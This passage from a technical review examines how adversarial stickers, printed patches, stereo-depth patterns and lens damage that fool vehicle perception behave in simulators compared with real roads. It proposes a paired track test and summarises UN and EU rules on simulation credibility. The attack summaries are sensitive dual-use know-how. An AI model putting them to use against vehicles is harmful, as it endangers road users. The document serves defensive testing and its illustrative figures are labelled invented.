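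Their measure of consistency also compares only averages. If a printed patch succeeds in 45.3% of images and a rendered one in 46.0%, their results could still differ on as many as 91% of the images. A tester should count how often both versions of the same image give the same result.

Zhu and colleagues also printed their AdvAD patches, which they had optimised against several detectors at once. They photographed printed images, then placed printed patches on vehicles outdoors and in scenes with people. They report high success rates but give only example pictures, without numbers. The pictures show that the patches can work after printing, but they are not enough to calculate a gap.

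### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial sign recognition are the best evidence that published results can overstate the threat to real products. Their stickers succeeded in two of the 30 combinations described earlier, an overall rate of 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

Poor reproduction of the attacks does not explain the difference. Before testing the cars, the researchers repeated three attacks on the public models those attacks were designed for. The success rates were 60.5% (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%).

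The difference reflects more than the move from simulation to the road. The cars' models, cameras and image processing were unknown, so the stickers had to transfer to a different model as well as work on a real car. An attacker with the cars' own model weights might do much better. The tests covered only stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the success rate in each combination was either 0% or 100%, so the average doesn't describe any of the cars well.

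The cars' memory for signs, which is separate from the image, also contributes to the gap. A simulated driving agent with only an ordinary tracker, which typically forgets an object within three seconds, makes hiding attacks look more dangerous than they are and appearing attacks look less dangerous. Under some conditions, the memory makes the success rates of the two types of attack differ by at least 93.8 percentage points.

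Memory can also change which attack a developer should train against. Wang and colleagues found that some design features seemed to raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 points, but raised it by only about 1 point once they included memory. The developer has to correct this error by adding memory to the simulated agent, because a better renderer would not fix it.

### Threats that a simulator may miss

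The stereo attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues relies on camera details that a simulator can easily leave out. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to calibration, which aligns the two images before the software matches them. If a developer uses CARLA's exact depth instead of a stereo camera, the attack's repeating pattern has no effect, and the developer sees no threat. To reproduce the attack, the simulator has to render both camera images and process them with the same calibration and matching software as the car.

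The tests covered two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with laser data, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, the pattern made obstacles appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer. Tests in CARLA ran at speeds of up to 40 km/h. In a real driving setting, a widely used driving system made an emergency stop after half a second of false depth.

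The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving test, in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and made part of it appear closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that repeating patterns also occur without an attacker, for example on a striped fence. A simulator that omits the effect would therefore miss an ordinary safety problem as well as attacks.

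*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports an attack on a camera's optics. In one test, the researchers put a scratched glass cover over only one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The estimated depth changed, although the scene and the camera stayed the same. A simulator with perfect lenses can't reproduce this error, however realistic its streets look. The two defences they tested in daytime left roughly 30 to 45% of the error.

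A developer can look for such omissions by asking what an attacker could do at each of the seven stages above. If the simulator does not model a stage, the developer should test that stage on real hardware or state that the results do not cover it.

### Does a defence trained in simulation work on the road?

There is very little direct evidence on whether robustness gained in simulation carries over to the road. No published study seems to have trained a perception model on adversarial patterns rendered in a driving simulator, measured the benefit there, and then measured it again on a real vehicle against printed attacks. Most papers that include tests on real objects evaluate only the attack, not a model trained to resist it.

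Neither of the closest results comes from a detector that was adversarially trained in a simulator and then tested on real objects. In *REAP*, adversarially trained detectors stopped almost all of the attacks with only a small loss of clean performance, but both training and testing used digital patches on photographs. In the AdROD tests with a real sign and a printed patch, the detector trained on attacked stop signs did well. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of object, and the training did not take place in a simulator.

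According to the University of Florida, the stereo team tested its defence in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The defence changes how the software responds to repeating patterns instead of training it on more examples. Rampazzi prefers fixing the root cause to "just adding more data". This is a strong argument against starting with adversarial training for stereo matching, where the team could identify the cause. The argument is weaker for a detector that misses a patterned car, because nobody can point to one faulty step.

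The gap for a defence can differ greatly from the gap for an attack. Let $b$ be the benefit of the training, which is the attack's effect on the original model minus its effect on the trained one:

$$b=a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{trained}},\qquad \text{share of the benefit kept}=\frac{b_{\text{road}}}{b_{\text{sim}}}$$

These invented figures, in percentage points, show how the result depends on the attack:

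| Attack | Effect on original model | Effect on trained model | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed and tested in the simulator | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| The same patterns, printed | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Patterns optimised on the real camera | 70 | 25 | 45 |

The printed patterns had little effect on the original model, so the training had little to prevent. This is why the training seems to keep only 8% of its benefit against them, while it keeps 75% against the stronger patterns. A tester who has only weak road attacks therefore cannot tell whether the defence has failed.

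A defence trained in simulation may lose its benefit on the road. If every attacked image in training contains perfectly sharp, saturated squares, the model may learn to ignore those without becoming robust to the duller ones that a camera records. It may also have become worse at recognising real objects, which clean drives in the simulator would not reveal. But training against strong rendered patterns could also make a faded print easier to resist. Only a road test can show whether this gain outweighs the losses.

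### A paired test on a closed track

A paired test repeats the same approach in the simulator and on the track, so that differences between sites do not distort the comparison. For the sticker on the stop sign, it could work as follows:

1. Choose a junction on a closed track and rebuild it in the simulator, with the same sign, camera height and lens.
2. Prepare six signs: one without a sticker, one with a random pattern, and two for each of the original and the trained model. Of these two, optimise one pattern in the simulator and the other in front of the real camera.
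3. Drive past each sign 20 times in random order, so that changes in daylight do not favour one sign. Record the images, the car's exact position, the exposure and the light level in lux.
4. Render every approach from the recorded positions and in matching light. Run both models on the real and the rendered images.
5. Let each model drive the car in turn, with a safety driver and no other traffic, and record the speed at the stop line. Repeat these drives in the simulator.
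6. Compare the results drive by drive, then separately for each range of distance and light.

Step 3 takes 120 approaches, or six hours at three minutes each. Both models can use the same recordings because the test in step 4 is open-loop. In step 5, each model needs only four of the signs: the plain one, the random pattern and the two patterns made for it. At 20 drives per sign for each model, this adds 160 drives, or eight hours. The developer can learn little about other places from one junction, so a few drives at each of several sites would be better than many more at the first.

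For each attack, the tester can sort the paired drives into four groups. Suppose 40 pairs give this result:

| | Attack succeeds on the road | Attack fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in the simulator | 10 | 12 |
| Attack fails in the simulator | 2 | 16 |

The attack succeeds in 55% of simulated drives and 30% of real ones. In 14 pairs of simulated and real drives, the attack worked in only one of the two, and in 12 of these it worked only in the simulator. If simulator-only and real-only successes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in only about 1.3% of such tests, provided the pairs are independent. The simulator therefore overstates this attack's success rate. But the tester should first examine the two drives in which only the real attack worked, since testing in simulation alone would have missed these threats.

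The tester can find out where the attack loses its effect by adding the stages one at a time. A photograph of the printed sticker under a laboratory lamp includes the printing and the camera. Parking the car in front of the sign adds daylight and distance, and driving adds motion blur. If the attack works from the parked car but fails at 50 km/h, better print colours in the simulator will not help.

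### Narrowing the gap

Printing is the easiest stage to measure. The developer prints a chart of several hundred colours on the material an attacker would use, photographs it with the car's camera and records which camera colour each file colour produces. The simulator then uses these measured colours for every pattern. It can interpolate between them, which still provides a gradient for the attack. If the test covers headlights at night, the chart has to include the sign's own material.

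*AdvScene* found that a common penalty on colours that printers cannot reproduce hardly changed the range of views from which patches worked. The comparison used rendered patches, which keep their colours whether or not a printer could produce them, so it could not measure the penalty's main benefit.

To simulate the camera, the developer can apply lens blur, exposure, noise and image processing to each rendered image in the order they occur in the car. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London describes how his employer, the simulator company rFpro, compared its camera model with theoretical and experimental data and calibrated how materials reflect light. Such checks are useful, but they apply to the cameras the supplier measured. A developer should photograph a colour chart and a sharp black edge with the car's own camera, render both, and compare the colours and the width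 of the edge.

For conditions that remain unknown, such as how dirty the windscreen will be, the developer can vary the rendering, using measured ranges where possible. If the camera's exposure time ranged from 2 to 30 ms during the recorded drives, the training images should cover that range. Far wider ranges would weaken the patterns, for the reason Athalye and colleagues found with expectation over transformation.

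A simulated reconstruction of a real site removes most of the difference in surroundings between simulator and road, but the lighting stays as it was when the site was recorded. Reconstructions are most useful for a final check of the places where an attack would do the most harm, after the model has been trained in a game engine with varied lighting.

The developer should judge each improvement by how much it reduces the gap, not by how realistic the images look. In *AdvScene*, clean renders differed from the photographs by 0.137 on average, or about 35 of 255 levels if values run from 0 to 1, yet the overall success rates were almost equal. A realistic image can still have the wrong contrast on the few squares that the attack depends on.

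### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. The rules come in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 for countries such as the United States to write into their own law. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) and *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by the test-software company Foretellix, both give January 2027.

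The rules are built around a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to London, the draft technical regulation required manufacturers to document the assumptions, limitations, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors of their simulation tools, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It set no fixed threshold for accuracy, but required the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk.

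GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents, lists an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote. The amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations. According to the European Commission's explanatory note, *ADS* (2026), assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's results, but these tests are expected to stay within the tool's scope and capability.

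Simulation alone is not enough for a safety case. According to Foretellix, assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations. The company sells software for measuring this coverage, so it may emphasize this part of the regulation, but it quotes the relevant paragraphs.

A separate UN regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers driver-assistance systems and includes an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tools. The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging simulation results. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

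Important details of the UN rules are still undecided in December 2026. A guidance document that also covers test environments is due for adoption in March 2027, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The group that will revise the rules first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. A separate UN workshop discussed virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it did not settle how to define levels of credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

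Neither London nor Foretellix mentions adversarial patterns when describing the rules. A manufacturer could therefore show that a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic well without knowing how well it reproduces an adversarial sticker. Developers could address this in the scope documentation that the rules require. After the paired test, for example, they could state that the simulator is valid for matt printed patterns on stop signs, from 15 to 45 m, in dry daylight, and give the measured gap for each distance range. Glossy stickers, projected light and night driving would fall outside that scope until someone has tested them.
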